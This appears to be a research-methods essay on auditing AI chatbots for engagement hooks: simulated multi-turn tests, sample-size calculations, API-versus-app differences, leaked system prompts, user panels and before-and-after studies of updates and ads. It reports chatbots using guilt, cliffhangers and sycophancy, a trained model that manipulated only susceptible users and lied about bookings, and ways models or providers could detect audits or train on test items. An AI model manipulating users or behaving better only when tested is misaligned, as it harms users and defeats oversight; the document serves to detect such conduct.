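Test conversations should run for many turns, because a clean first reply doesn't reliably predict how the assistant will behave later. In *Eudaimonia*, a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user continue 270 conversations for three more exchanges. When a particular fault was absent from the first reply, it appeared later 45.9% of the time. They also searched real ChatGPT conversations that had started well. Of the 273 faults they confirmed there, 126 were engagement hooks, nearly twice as many as any other kind.

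When the task is finished, the simulated user should say so, then say goodbye in the next message. Responses to goodbyes should be scored separately because researchers have found companion apps using guilt and teasers at that point. The script must also specify how the user responds if the assistant makes an offer, for example by declining once and saying goodbye again. Without such a rule, one simulated user may accept every offer and another none, and the test would partly measure how polite the simulator is. The length of a simulated conversation is nearly worthless as evidence for the same reason.

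Raters then mark each reply against a written rubric without knowing which version of the assistant wrote it. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, whose ratings they need to check against people's. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this with 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. An individual clinician's ratings correlated 0.49 with the model's and only 0.41 with another clinician's. The model therefore did about as well as a second clinician would have, but the clinicians didn't agree much with each other either.

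Researchers should repeat the whole test whenever the assistant changes, using the same scripts, simulated user and scoring model. If they have to replace the scoring model, they should rescore the old replies with the new one, because a stricter scoring model would otherwise make the assistant seem worse even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose that 20% of conversations with the current version contain at least one hook, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The number of conversations they need with each version is

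$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two hook rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting $z_{\beta}$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090$$

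Large changes need far fewer. About 80 conversations per version are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%.

The formula assumes independent conversations, and running the gym email 1,090 times would violate that assumption. If researchers run 100 scripts 11 times each, and results from the same script have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,100 conversations carry about as much information as 1,100/(1 + 10 × 0.3), or 275, independent ones. Sending both versions the same scripts recovers some of the lost information, because a script that invites hooks from one version will tend to invite them from the other. Writing more scripts is still better than repeating a few.

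Scoring errors also increase the number of conversations needed. If the scorer is right 82.5% of the time, both for conversations with hooks and for those without, a true rise from 20% to 25% will look like a rise from 30.5% to 33.75%. Detecting that takes about 3,200 conversations per version, roughly three times as many as with error-free scoring. Spending an extra week improving the rubric may therefore help more than adding another thousand conversations.

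### What published benchmarks measure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One category is called "user retention", but it covers whether a chatbot tries to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The models did this in 77% of replies on average, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

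These figures provide little evidence about engagement hooks, because the prompts were adversarial and each conversation was a single message and a reply. An assistant could score badly for being too friendly to a lonely person, even if it never suggested another message, and one that ended every recipe with a teaser could still score well. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) has since expanded the approach to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models.

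*Eudaimonia* comes much closer. It treats engagement hooks as one of nine faults, and a reply fails if it contains any of eight patterns. The examples and innocent uses in this table are illustrations.

| Pattern in the rubric | Example | When it could serve the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger | "There's one trick most people miss. Want it?" | Rarely, since the assistant could just give the trick |
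| Open loop | "Next time, let's go into the tax side" | The user must find a document first |
| Guilt | "I was starting to think you'd left me" | Hardly ever |
| Constant availability | "Day or night, I'm here" | The user has asked when they can get help |
| Invitation to return | "Drop by again soon" | The task takes several days, like a training plan |
| Excitement at the user's presence | "You've made my day by showing up" | Only if the user wants a chatty companion, which the rubric allows |
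| Call to action | "Have a go and tell me what happens" | A repair may need a second attempt |
| Too much warmth | An affectionate farewell after a factual question | The question hinted at distress |

Huang and colleagues selected 322 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and had language models write 647 more like them. Each message came with a list of faults to check for, and about 510 of the 3,147 checks were for hooks. Their main scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of the 26 models tested, more than 50 percentage points below the highest.

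Across all nine faults, xAI's failure rate fell in 19 months from 67.3% of checks for Grok 3, the worst result, to 13.8% for Grok 4.7, the best. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of checks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. The size of xAI's improvement makes it harder for any provider to argue that such behaviour is unavoidable with this technology, but it doesn't explain why xAI's earlier models behaved that way.

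Huang and colleagues kept messages that had already led at least one older model to misbehave, so the 49.3% doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations contain a hook. They also looked for casual conversation and filtered out programming, homework and plain factual questions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what happens after the assistant finishes a practical task, such as someone's gym email.

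Hooks were also among the hardest faults to score automatically. On a sample of 20 replies, two people applying the rubric agreed 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's scores matched the human raters' 82.5% of the time, but GPT-5.4's matched only 57.5% of the time. Across the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of replies for hooks. When the researchers paraphrased a message without changing its meaning, the verdict on hooks flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other fault, though the comparisons came from only two original messages.

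Huang and colleagues got almost the same overall ranking of models from each scorer they used. A claim that one version uses more hooks than another can therefore be sound even when both percentages are unreliable. Researchers should write each script in several wordings and avoid comparing rates from different scorers.

### When a hook is also a useful offer

The main objection to all of these tests is that the same offer can be a hook for one user and useful to another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vaccine vials, and then a fake internal response denying everything. Someone writing a thriller might have welcomed these offers, but the simulated user suspected a real conspiracy, and each offer drew the conversation further into it.

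The objection is strong for offers to do more work, but weak for messages that make users feel guilty about leaving and for cliffhangers, where the assistant withholds information it has. Raters should score these three behaviours separately, because a combined rate could rise just because the assistant had started offering to format tables.

Researchers can also have the simulated user ask at the start for the answer and nothing else. Any later offer then goes against what the user asked for, whatever their other needs. If this request cuts the old version's hook rate from 25% to 5%, but the new version's only from 30% to 20%, the new version has become worse at following it. The assistant may have forgotten the request after fifteen turns, so the script should also include an unrelated instruction, such as avoiding bullet points. If the assistant still follows that instruction but keeps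 making offers, forgetting is unlikely to explain them.

Another control is to give half the simulated users a need that an offer would meet. In the gym example, those users might mention that they have also paid for a personal trainer. A helpful assistant should be more likely to offer to write to a trainer if the user has mentioned one. The assistant's offers follow users' needs if it makes an extra offer to 60% of these users and 15% of the others, but not if it makes one to 60% of both groups.

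The simulated user can also accept the assistant's offer of more, so that raters can judge what was on offer. Raters should see the original request, the first answer and the follow-up, and decide whether the follow-up adds anything and whether it belonged in the first answer. If the assistant offers "one trick most people miss" and then only restates part of its first answer, raters can call the offer a hook without knowing much about the user.

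Comparing assistants also helps. An offer to adjust a cake recipe for high altitude is probably natural if every assistant makes it, but if one assistant makes such offers three times as often as the rest, its provider should explain why.

### The developer interface and the app

Most researchers test through the API. Huang and colleagues, for example, sent each opening message through it without a system prompt. People who use the app may get different replies.

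Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the API and the app for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other, five times each, with memory turned off. Across nine benchmarks, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The seven systems also ranked differently, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between their API and app rankings.

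None of the nine benchmarks counts hooks, but one measures a related habit. It records how often the model sides with the writer in both a personal dispute and a rewritten version with right and wrong reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode scored 19 points better. An auditor who used only the API would have badly underestimated how readily these apps agreed with users.

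Kirgis and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of two ChatGPT models, both through the API and in the chat window, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure small differences reliably, but a nearly twofold gap is hard to dismiss. Because the direction of the difference varies, auditors can't correct API results with a fixed adjustment.

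The model's behaviour through the API can also change without warning. In August 2025, a test of the same 14 scenarios found about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour from ChatGPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, they found far more protective than harmful behaviour. Results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, so a change in the testing method is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who tested the API in August and the app in October could easily have mistaken an update for a difference between the app and the API.

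Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour by adding publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. For the five models with such prompts, the average size of the accuracy gap fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the models' sampling and reasoning settings didn't close the gap either. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that each app ran the same model as the API. Outsiders face both problems whenever they try to reproduce an app through an API.

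Outsiders therefore have to test the app itself, which is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, 1,090 conversations of ten messages each would take about nine days of continuous running for each version. Providers' terms may also forbid automated use. A reasonable compromise is to run the large sample through the API and repeat about 80 of the same conversations in the app. This would detect a hook rate of 40% in the app against 20% through the API, but it would usually miss a gap of five percentage points.

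### What system prompts add

A system prompt can't explain everything an app does, but it is the closest thing to a written order that outsiders are likely to see. Because someone at the company chose its words, it is better evidence of intent than a clingy habit, which a model can pick up by accident.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited prompts from 88 commercial AI products, using public collections of leaked or published prompts. A language model proposed passages, trained annotators screened them, and an instruction counted as problematic only if three experts all agreed. They found at least one such instruction in 34 products (38.6%). One prompt has the assistant steer the conversation somewhere new without being asked and declare, "I never close a conversation with my answer," which is difficult to explain as plain helpfulness.

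The audit also covered privacy, truthfulness and other matters, so the 38.6% is not the share of products tuned for engagement. In the category for user agency and manipulation, 18.2% of products had a problem, and a recurring one was that coding tools and other agents acted without asking for confirmation. Neither figure includes one of the most blatant instructions in the collection, "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." The experts put it in a separate group of borderline cases. Some customers may want that behaviour from a voice companion, but in a general assistant the instruction would be strong evidence of engagement tuning.

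A prompt without such lines is only weak evidence against tuning, since a provider can train the same habit into the model. Leaked prompts may also be incomplete or fake. Lin and colleagues asked the collections' maintainers how they had gathered the texts and compared copies of the same prompt across collections. Matching copies make it less likely that someone invented the prompt, unless they all come from the same leak.

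Researchers can measure the effect of a suspicious line in the prompt by running the model through the API with the whole prompt and again with that line deleted. If the hook rate is 35% with the line and 15% without it, the line raises the hook rate. If the two rates are the same, the hooks must have another source, though the line is still evidence of what its author wanted.

### Hooks aimed at a few people

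In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated feedback, and it manipulated only the 2% of users who were susceptible. To check that the model was reacting to the person, the researchers gave it two conversations that differed only in how the user's character was described. It behaved harmfully in one and properly in the other. The pattern also appeared when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible, so the model could learn from other cues.

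An average over typical users would almost certainly miss this. Imagine an update that raises the hook rate from 20% to 80% for 2% of users and leaves it at 20% for everyone else. The average becomes

$$0.98 \times 20\% + 0.02 \times 80\% = 21.2\%$$

Detecting a rise of 1.2 points would take about 17,800 conversations per version. A test with 1,090 would detect it about one time in ten. Recruiting real people wouldn't solve the problem, because in a random group of 50 there is a 36% chance that nobody is susceptible.

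Testing by type of user is much more efficient. With 30 profiles and 25 conversations for each, or 750 conversations per version, a jump from 20% to 80% in one profile would usually be clear, even after researchers tighten the threshold to account for the 30 comparisons. But one of the profiles has to resemble the people the assistant has learned to exploit. The 30 users that Weilnhammer and colleagues created are a sensible start, but a model could respond to something nobody thought to include, such as spelling mistakes.

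Scoring models may also miss subtler cases. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant that had lied about failed bookings stopped lying and instead began talking people out of booking. Language models were good at recognising blatant harm, such as encouraging drug use, but less reliable at recognising this kind of nudging. A rubric written around obvious phrases would probably have the same weakness.

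Williams and colleagues saw the same kinds of harm in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that a provider's assistant targets hooks in this way. The experiments are a reason to look for such targeting and to distrust an average that shows no problem.

### How a provider could pass without changing its product

The easiest way for a provider to game a scripted test is to train on it. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept 229 longer conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the two lowest failure rates on both sets, so memorised answers can't explain all of their improvement. A good result on the opening messages can mislead even when the provider hasn't trained on them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released three months before the messages became public, ranked sixth on them but fourteenth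 of 16 on the longer conversations.

General safety training can have a similar effect. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, their models scored better on tests of toxicity and sycophancy but still manipulated susceptible users nearly as much as before.

A provider could also remove hooks only from the places where researchers look. It could keep them out of the API but put them in the app. It could also replace "come back soon" in the reply with three suggested questions underneath, or with a notification the next morning. A test that scores only text would record an improvement in each case, although the product might draw users back just as strongly.

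Wang and colleagues turned memory off, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so both tests would also miss hooks that depend on knowing a user's worries and habits. They would miss these hooks even if nobody at the company had planned to fool auditors.

A chatbot might also detect a test and behave better during it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case of a chatbot mentioning that it was being audited, and the clinicians thought only 1% of the exchanges were clearly artificial. But a chatbot may detect a test without mentioning it, and a scripted user who finishes every task and says a polite goodbye could become easy to recognise.

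Testers can make all of this harder by using accounts for several weeks before the test, recording the buttons and notifications as well as the text, and keeping half their scripts secret. If an assistant rarely uses hooks on the published scripts but often does on secret ones of the same difficulty, it was probably trained on the published set. The provider may not have intended that, because public test questions often end up in training data, but it could no longer cite its good score on the published scripts as evidence that it had fixed the problem.

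## Following real users over time

Only real people can return to an assistant or decide they have had enough of it. Researchers can study both with a user panel, a group of users who let them repeat the same measurements over weeks or months. The researchers need a record of what each member did with the assistant and whether that member later thought it was worth doing.

### Setting up a panel

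Most studies so far have recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A panel meant to detect engagement tuning should start months before the changes it will study and deliberately include many heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) oversampled heavy users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Most people had used it on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained few heavy users. They instead drew about 250 users who had been active on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to fifty or more. Researchers can weight the groups afterwards to describe users in general.

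Members can get their records from the provider. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT users can also export their data from their account settings. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had 300 people request their ChatGPT files and upload them to a website the team had built. The team paid $2 for a survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 for other files. The conversation file lists the time of each message and the model that answered, so researchers can often tell when a person's model changed. Half of the donors lived in the United States, so a panel need not be limited to Europe.

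An export also covers the months before the person had heard of the research. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know someone is logging their conversations. Later exports will have this problem, but researchers can check how serious it is by comparing each member's use just before and just after joining.

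The surveys can be short. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. A monthly survey could measure endorsed value by showing members three of their own conversations, picked at random, and asking whether each was worth the time and how long they had meant to stay. Without the random pick, members would mostly judge the conversations they remember best.

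Mitchell and colleagues list questionnaires on compulsive use, emotional attachment and dependence that researchers could give users every few months. They also caution against having a model estimate people's state of mind from their messages. Such estimates would be especially risky here, because a warmer assistant may get warmer messages from people who feel no better.

The consent form should cover the linking of survey answers to conversations, which people and models will read the text, and how long the researchers will keep it. The researchers can honestly describe the study as being about how people use assistants, without mentioning hooks, because members who had read about hooks would start noticing them.

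### Dropouts and private content

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people to talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks, and 76% stayed to the end. Losing a quarter of a panel can hide the effect it was set up to find. Suppose an update lowers the share of a 1,000-member panel who find their use worthwhile from 75% to 70%. If 40% of the dissatisfied members then stop answering, but only 20% of the satisfied ones do, 560 satisfied and 180 dissatisfied people remain. The researchers would report that 76% find their use worthwhile and miss the decline.

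Cautious researchers would report satisfaction as a range, from 56% if none of the missing members were satisfied to 82% if all were. They can't conclude much from a range that wide, but they can narrow it by offering a random sample of dropouts a larger payment for one last survey. They should also keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, since the change under study may be why they left.

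Conversations with assistants are often private. In the collection assembled by Karnam and colleagues, people revealed personal data in 35% of conversations. Details about family and friends, who never agreed to take part, were among the most common kinds. The team didn't collect the file with names and contact details, and will delete the data within three years of the project's end. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the conversations, on the grounds that OpenAI already had them. That justification wouldn't apply to researchers who sent Claude conversations to an OpenAI model.

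A stricter design would keep the text on the member's own computer, where a small program could read the export, count the closing offers, note the times of use and send only the counts and times to the researchers. But the researchers couldn't recount later with a better definition of a hook. Letting members remove conversations before donating is considerate, but they will probably remove the most intimate ones, where hooks may matter most.

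### What donated histories contain

The 300 donors gave Karnam and colleagues 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, in a collection called InVivoGPT. Each donor had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Only 837 of the 2.6 million users in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, meet that standard, and nearly 95% of WildChat's users appear only once. When Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of those 837 users, the donors had more exchanges per conversation (6.0 versus 2.6) and longer records (714 days on average versus 333).

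WildChat's users also knew from the start that their conversations would be shared in exchange for free access. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that many of its later messages are templates apparently written by software. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, so someone who came back from a different address would seem never to have returned. This makes it a poor source for measuring retention, though it is useful for studying single conversations.

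In InVivoGPT, Karnam and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT ended each reply with a suggestion, meaning a question or a request for information, and whether the user followed it. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored one in 24.6%, and ChatGPT made none in the remaining 57.1%. The share of conversations with at least one followed suggestion was about 11% before GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and rose to almost 50% afterwards.

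The rise is consistent with engagement tuning, but helpfulness could also produce it, because the count includes questions that ChatGPT needed to ask to give a good answer. People's use of ChatGPT also changed. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of conversations about programming fell by 52% and the share about health, where questions often need a follow-up, rose by 33%.

Longer conversations could account for some of the rise too. If each exchange has an 11% chance of containing a followed suggestion, a conversation with six exchanges has a 50% chance of containing at least one. A rate per exchange, with topics held constant, would be better evidence. Hand-checked labels would also be better, since GPT-4o matched the human judgement on suggestions only 75% of the time and failed on the longest conversations.

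Another result is easier to attribute to the assistant. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like touches, such as saying it was glad, rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024. The share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. If users had become chattier and ChatGPT had copied them, both shares should have risen. This suggests that the model changed, but it doesn't show why.

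Following the same people matters because a change in who uses an assistant can be mistaken for a change in the assistant itself. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users for up to six months in 2024. Across all users, messages became more complex and people attempted harder tasks, but these shifts were about three times as large as those within individuals. Most of the change came from new users who differed from the earlier ones. If individuals' habits are normally this stable, a sudden change in the same people's use just after an update deserves attention.

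### How selected the donors are

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes another group, 767 people who donated their ChatGPT histories in early 2026. Of 4,600 people who answered the screening questions, 2,884 were eligible, meaning they had used ChatGPT for at least a month and at least once a week. About 27% of those donated. All lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada and had already completed more than ten Prolific studies.

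When the researchers asked the 767 for a second set of records months later, 425 sent them. Those who responded had used ChatGPT almost exactly as much as those who didn't respond, with a median of about one conversation every four days in both groups, which is reassuring about the second request. But the comparison doesn't cover the 2,117 eligible people who never donated, and someone who had confided a great deal to ChatGPT would have had good reason to refuse.

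Donated histories also cover only one company's product. Among the 408 people in the final analysis, 76.5% used another chatbot more than once a month. If their use of ChatGPT fell after an update, they might have been happier using it less, or they might have moved to Gemini. A panel should ask for exports from every assistant a member uses regularly.

Sehgal and colleagues were investigating whether people let ChatGPT answer paid surveys for them. Of the 408 people, 68% had done so at least once, but in only 1% of their submissions. In more than half of those submissions, ChatGPT had supplied answers about attitudes, preferences or other personal matters. So people in a study of an assistant's effects might occasionally have that assistant fill in the survey. At a rate of 1%, this would hardly change an average, and researchers with the chat history can usually find and remove these cases.

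### Loneliness, distress and very long conversations

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 237 of them also donated chat histories. Only 12% said they used it mainly for companionship, but 51% described their favourite bot in terms such as friend or romantic partner. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and the gap was wider among people who used the bots intensively.

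Intensive use on its own was associated with higher wellbeing, but the intensity scale also included questions about how emotionally connected people felt to the bots, so it partly measured enthusiasm. In the analysis based on donated chats, the positive association disappeared. An auditor who looked only at the first correlation might have concluded that more use was good for people.

Neither correlation shows how the app affected its users. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the bots for company, and such people tend to be less happy anyway. Zhang and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether the unhappiness or the use of bots for company came first. Donors also chose which chats to share, and the researchers couldn't tell how Character.AI had changed over the two years the chats covered.

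*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika respond to people in distress. GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, Replika asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response. Only the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study that followed people for four weeks, the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. Users donated the Character.AI and Replika transcripts, so differences between the three systems may reflect who took part and what they shared.

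Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Chu and colleagues sorted users' messages into five kinds and chatbots' replies into seven, then estimated

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives reply type $a$ to message type $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run reward that would make this choice sensible. It would be tempting to treat that reward as the one the company used in training. Chu and colleagues say explicitly that the method can't recover a training objective. In aggregate, its predictions were almost the same as those from simply counting how often each reply followed each kind of message.

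When users described inner distress, the probability that GPT-4.1 asked them a question fell by about 8 percentage points a week over the four weeks, while the model increasingly set limits or referred them elsewhere. A model tuned to prolong conversations would more likely have done the opposite. But the study used GPT-4.1 in a research chatbot with a minimal system prompt and scheduled weekly sessions, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

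Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much more extreme cases. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Most of these people's conversations were with GPT-4o. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

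Moore and colleagues' calculation can't establish that the chatbot used romance to keep people talking, because it compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left, and one halfway through a 50-message conversation has 25. The comparison therefore shows mainly that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues write that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". Users often expressed romantic interest first, and the chatbot was much more likely to express it just after the user had.

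Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will talk to it for a long time whether its maker tuned it for engagement, trained it on approval or did neither. The 19 people were in the study because something had gone badly wrong, so researchers can't use their chats to estimate how common such conversations are. The logs are good evidence of what severe harm looks like, and auditors can test for the behaviours in them. But the logs and the four weeks with GPT-4.1 are both weak evidence of tuning. A product change with a known date would help more, because researchers could compare the same people before and after it.

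### Before and after an update

An event study lines up everyone's records around the date of a change. For an update to an assistant, researchers could estimate

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k D^{k}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the outcome for person $i$ in week $t$, such as the number of messages exchanged after a task is done. $\alpha_i$ is that person's usual level, so the arrival of newcomers with different habits can't be mistaken for an effect of the update. $D^k_{it}$ is 1 if week $t$ falls $k$ weeks after the update and 0 otherwise, with negative values of $k$ for the weeks before. Each $\beta_k$ measures how much the outcome in that week differs from the outcome in the last week before the update, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else.

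If users send an average of 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 messages in the four weeks before an update and 1.6, 1.5 and 1.6 in the three weeks after, something happened in the week of the update. If the average instead goes from 1.0 to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 and keeps rising at the same rate, the update probably changed nothing. To distinguish a jump from a steady rise, researchers need many weeks of data from before the update, which exports can supply.

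The main assumption is that people would have carried on as before without the update. School holidays, exams and a week of news stories about AI can all make this false, and so can the time that members have spent with the assistant. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions over four weeks without any change to the model. If everyone had joined on the same day, researchers could easily have attributed that drop to an update in week three. Recruiting people at different times makes it easier to separate the effect of an update from the effect of time spent with the assistant.

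Detecting short-lived changes requires frequent data. A survey on the first of each month would have missed OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which lasted only days. If a panel of 3,000 spread its monthly surveys evenly over the month, about 300 people would answer in any three days. Message records would cover everyone on the panel, but the model's name wouldn't have revealed the change, because both versions were called GPT-4o.

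An update also tends to change several things at once. A release may fix mistakes, speed up responses and add a closing offer, and the event study measures only the combined effect of these changes.

### Comparing users with and without ads

A second group that didn't experience the change can stand in for what would have happened anyway. ChatGPT's ads provide one. They began on 9 February 2026 for adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers, while the more expensive Plus and Pro subscriptions stayed free of ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If ads led OpenAI to tune those two tiers for engagement, their users should have changed more than Plus users did. The difference-in-differences estimate is

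$$\delta = (\bar Y_{\text{ads, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{ads, before}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{no ads, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{no ads, before}})$$

where each $\bar Y$ is a group's average. The figures in this example are made up.

| Outcome | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that continue after the task is done | Free and Go | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| | Plus | 24% | 28% | +4 points |
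| Conversations that users later call worthwhile | Free and Go | 74% | 69% | −5 points |
| | Plus | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

Conversations continued more often in both groups, perhaps because the model had improved or winter had kept people indoors. The rise was 7 points among people with ads and 4 points among Plus users, a difference of 3 points. Endorsed value fell by 3 points more among people with ads than among Plus users. It doesn't matter that Plus users started from a different level, because we are comparing the changes within each group.

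The comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without ads. ChatGPT Plus users pay more and probably use ChatGPT for more of their work, so a new coding feature could affect them differently. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the months before February. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

People can also change groups. If 100 of 1,000 free users open ChatGPT ten times a week and the rest open it four times, the average is 4.6. If those 100 then buy Plus to avoid the ads, the average among the remaining free users falls to 4.0, although nobody has changed their habits. Analysts should therefore keep everyone in the tier they were in before the ads began. Even this baseline is imperfect, because OpenAI brought the Go tier to the United States only weeks before the ads, and some people had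 just changed their subscription.

OpenAI also had reasons to prepare for ads before showing any. If it had already tuned ChatGPT for engagement in the autumn of 2025, the "before" figures would include some of the effect. The ads might also change how much people use ChatGPT, by irritating them or sending them to a shop. A difference in what the assistant writes, such as more offers at the end of replies to Free users than to Plus users who make the same request, would be better evidence than a difference in how much the two groups use it.

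The most serious weakness is that all tiers may share one model. Suppose OpenAI wanted more ad revenue and trained the model in a way that raised the share of conversations that continue by 5 points in every tier. Free and Go would rise by as much as Plus, so the estimate would be zero. The comparison can detect only what differs between tiers, such as a system prompt, notifications or suggested follow-ups. A clear positive result would be informative, but a zero wouldn't rule out tuning toward engagement.

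The international rollout offers more dates. After the United States, ChatGPT ads expanded first to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then to 31 European countries in August, as Kitson reported in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries* (2026). Seven more Asian markets joined on 23 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*. The next expansion, on 21 October, brought the total to 89 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, or 83 according to The Information.

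Researchers can therefore compare free users in a country where ads have just launched with free users in a country where ads have yet to launch. These groups are more alike than Free and Plus users. Researchers can also combine the two comparisons. If the gap between Free and Plus widens by 3 points in countries with new ads and by 2 points in countries without ads, they can attribute only 1 point to the ads.

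The change was less sharp than launch dates suggest, though. In Europe, Kitson noted, brands could at first buy ads only through agencies, technology partners or OpenAI's own sales team, so people may have seen few ads in the first weeks. Members' reports of how many ads they saw would help. A country that doesn't have ads yet may already have the model that OpenAI trained with ads in mind, so the problem of the shared model remains.

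### When the servers were slow

Accidental changes in a service can also separate cause from correlation. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used slow servers to test whether waiting discourages people from asking more questions. Their main data came from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and compare the answers. Simply comparing fast and slow answers would mislead, because hard questions take longer to answer and may also lead to more follow-ups.

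Instead, they measured how slowly the same model had answered other visitors that day, after allowing for the length of the answers. Visitors can't influence this slowness, but it affects how long they wait. The method assumes that slow days don't attract different visitors or questions, and that slowness affects visitors only through the wait. Chen and colleagues found no sign that prompts or visitors differed on slow days. Answers on those days did contain less of the model's written reasoning, which casts some doubt on the second assumption, but the estimate hardly changed when they stopped adjusting for it.

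Across 324,029 conversations, making the first answer take about 2.7 times as long reduced the chance of a second question by 2.0 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. The standard error was 1.0 points, so this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Comparing all slow and fast answers, with the usual adjustments, gave a more precise estimate of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of answers. In 4.4 million replies from WildChat, users were also less likely to continue when congestion had slowed the reply.

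The estimated effect of waiting on returning within seven days was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.5. This is too imprecise to show that waiting has no effect, since the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 1.6 points to a small gain. People also visit compar:IA to compare models, often at school, so they have less reason to return to it than to their usual assistant.

The study suggests that if an update makes a sluggish assistant twice as fast, follow-up questions may rise by more than a percentage point even if the wording of its replies hasn't changed. Chai's experiment with a one-second delay also suggested that speed affects engagement. Researchers running event studies should therefore record response times along with the text, or they may mistake the effect of faster servers for tuning toward engagement.

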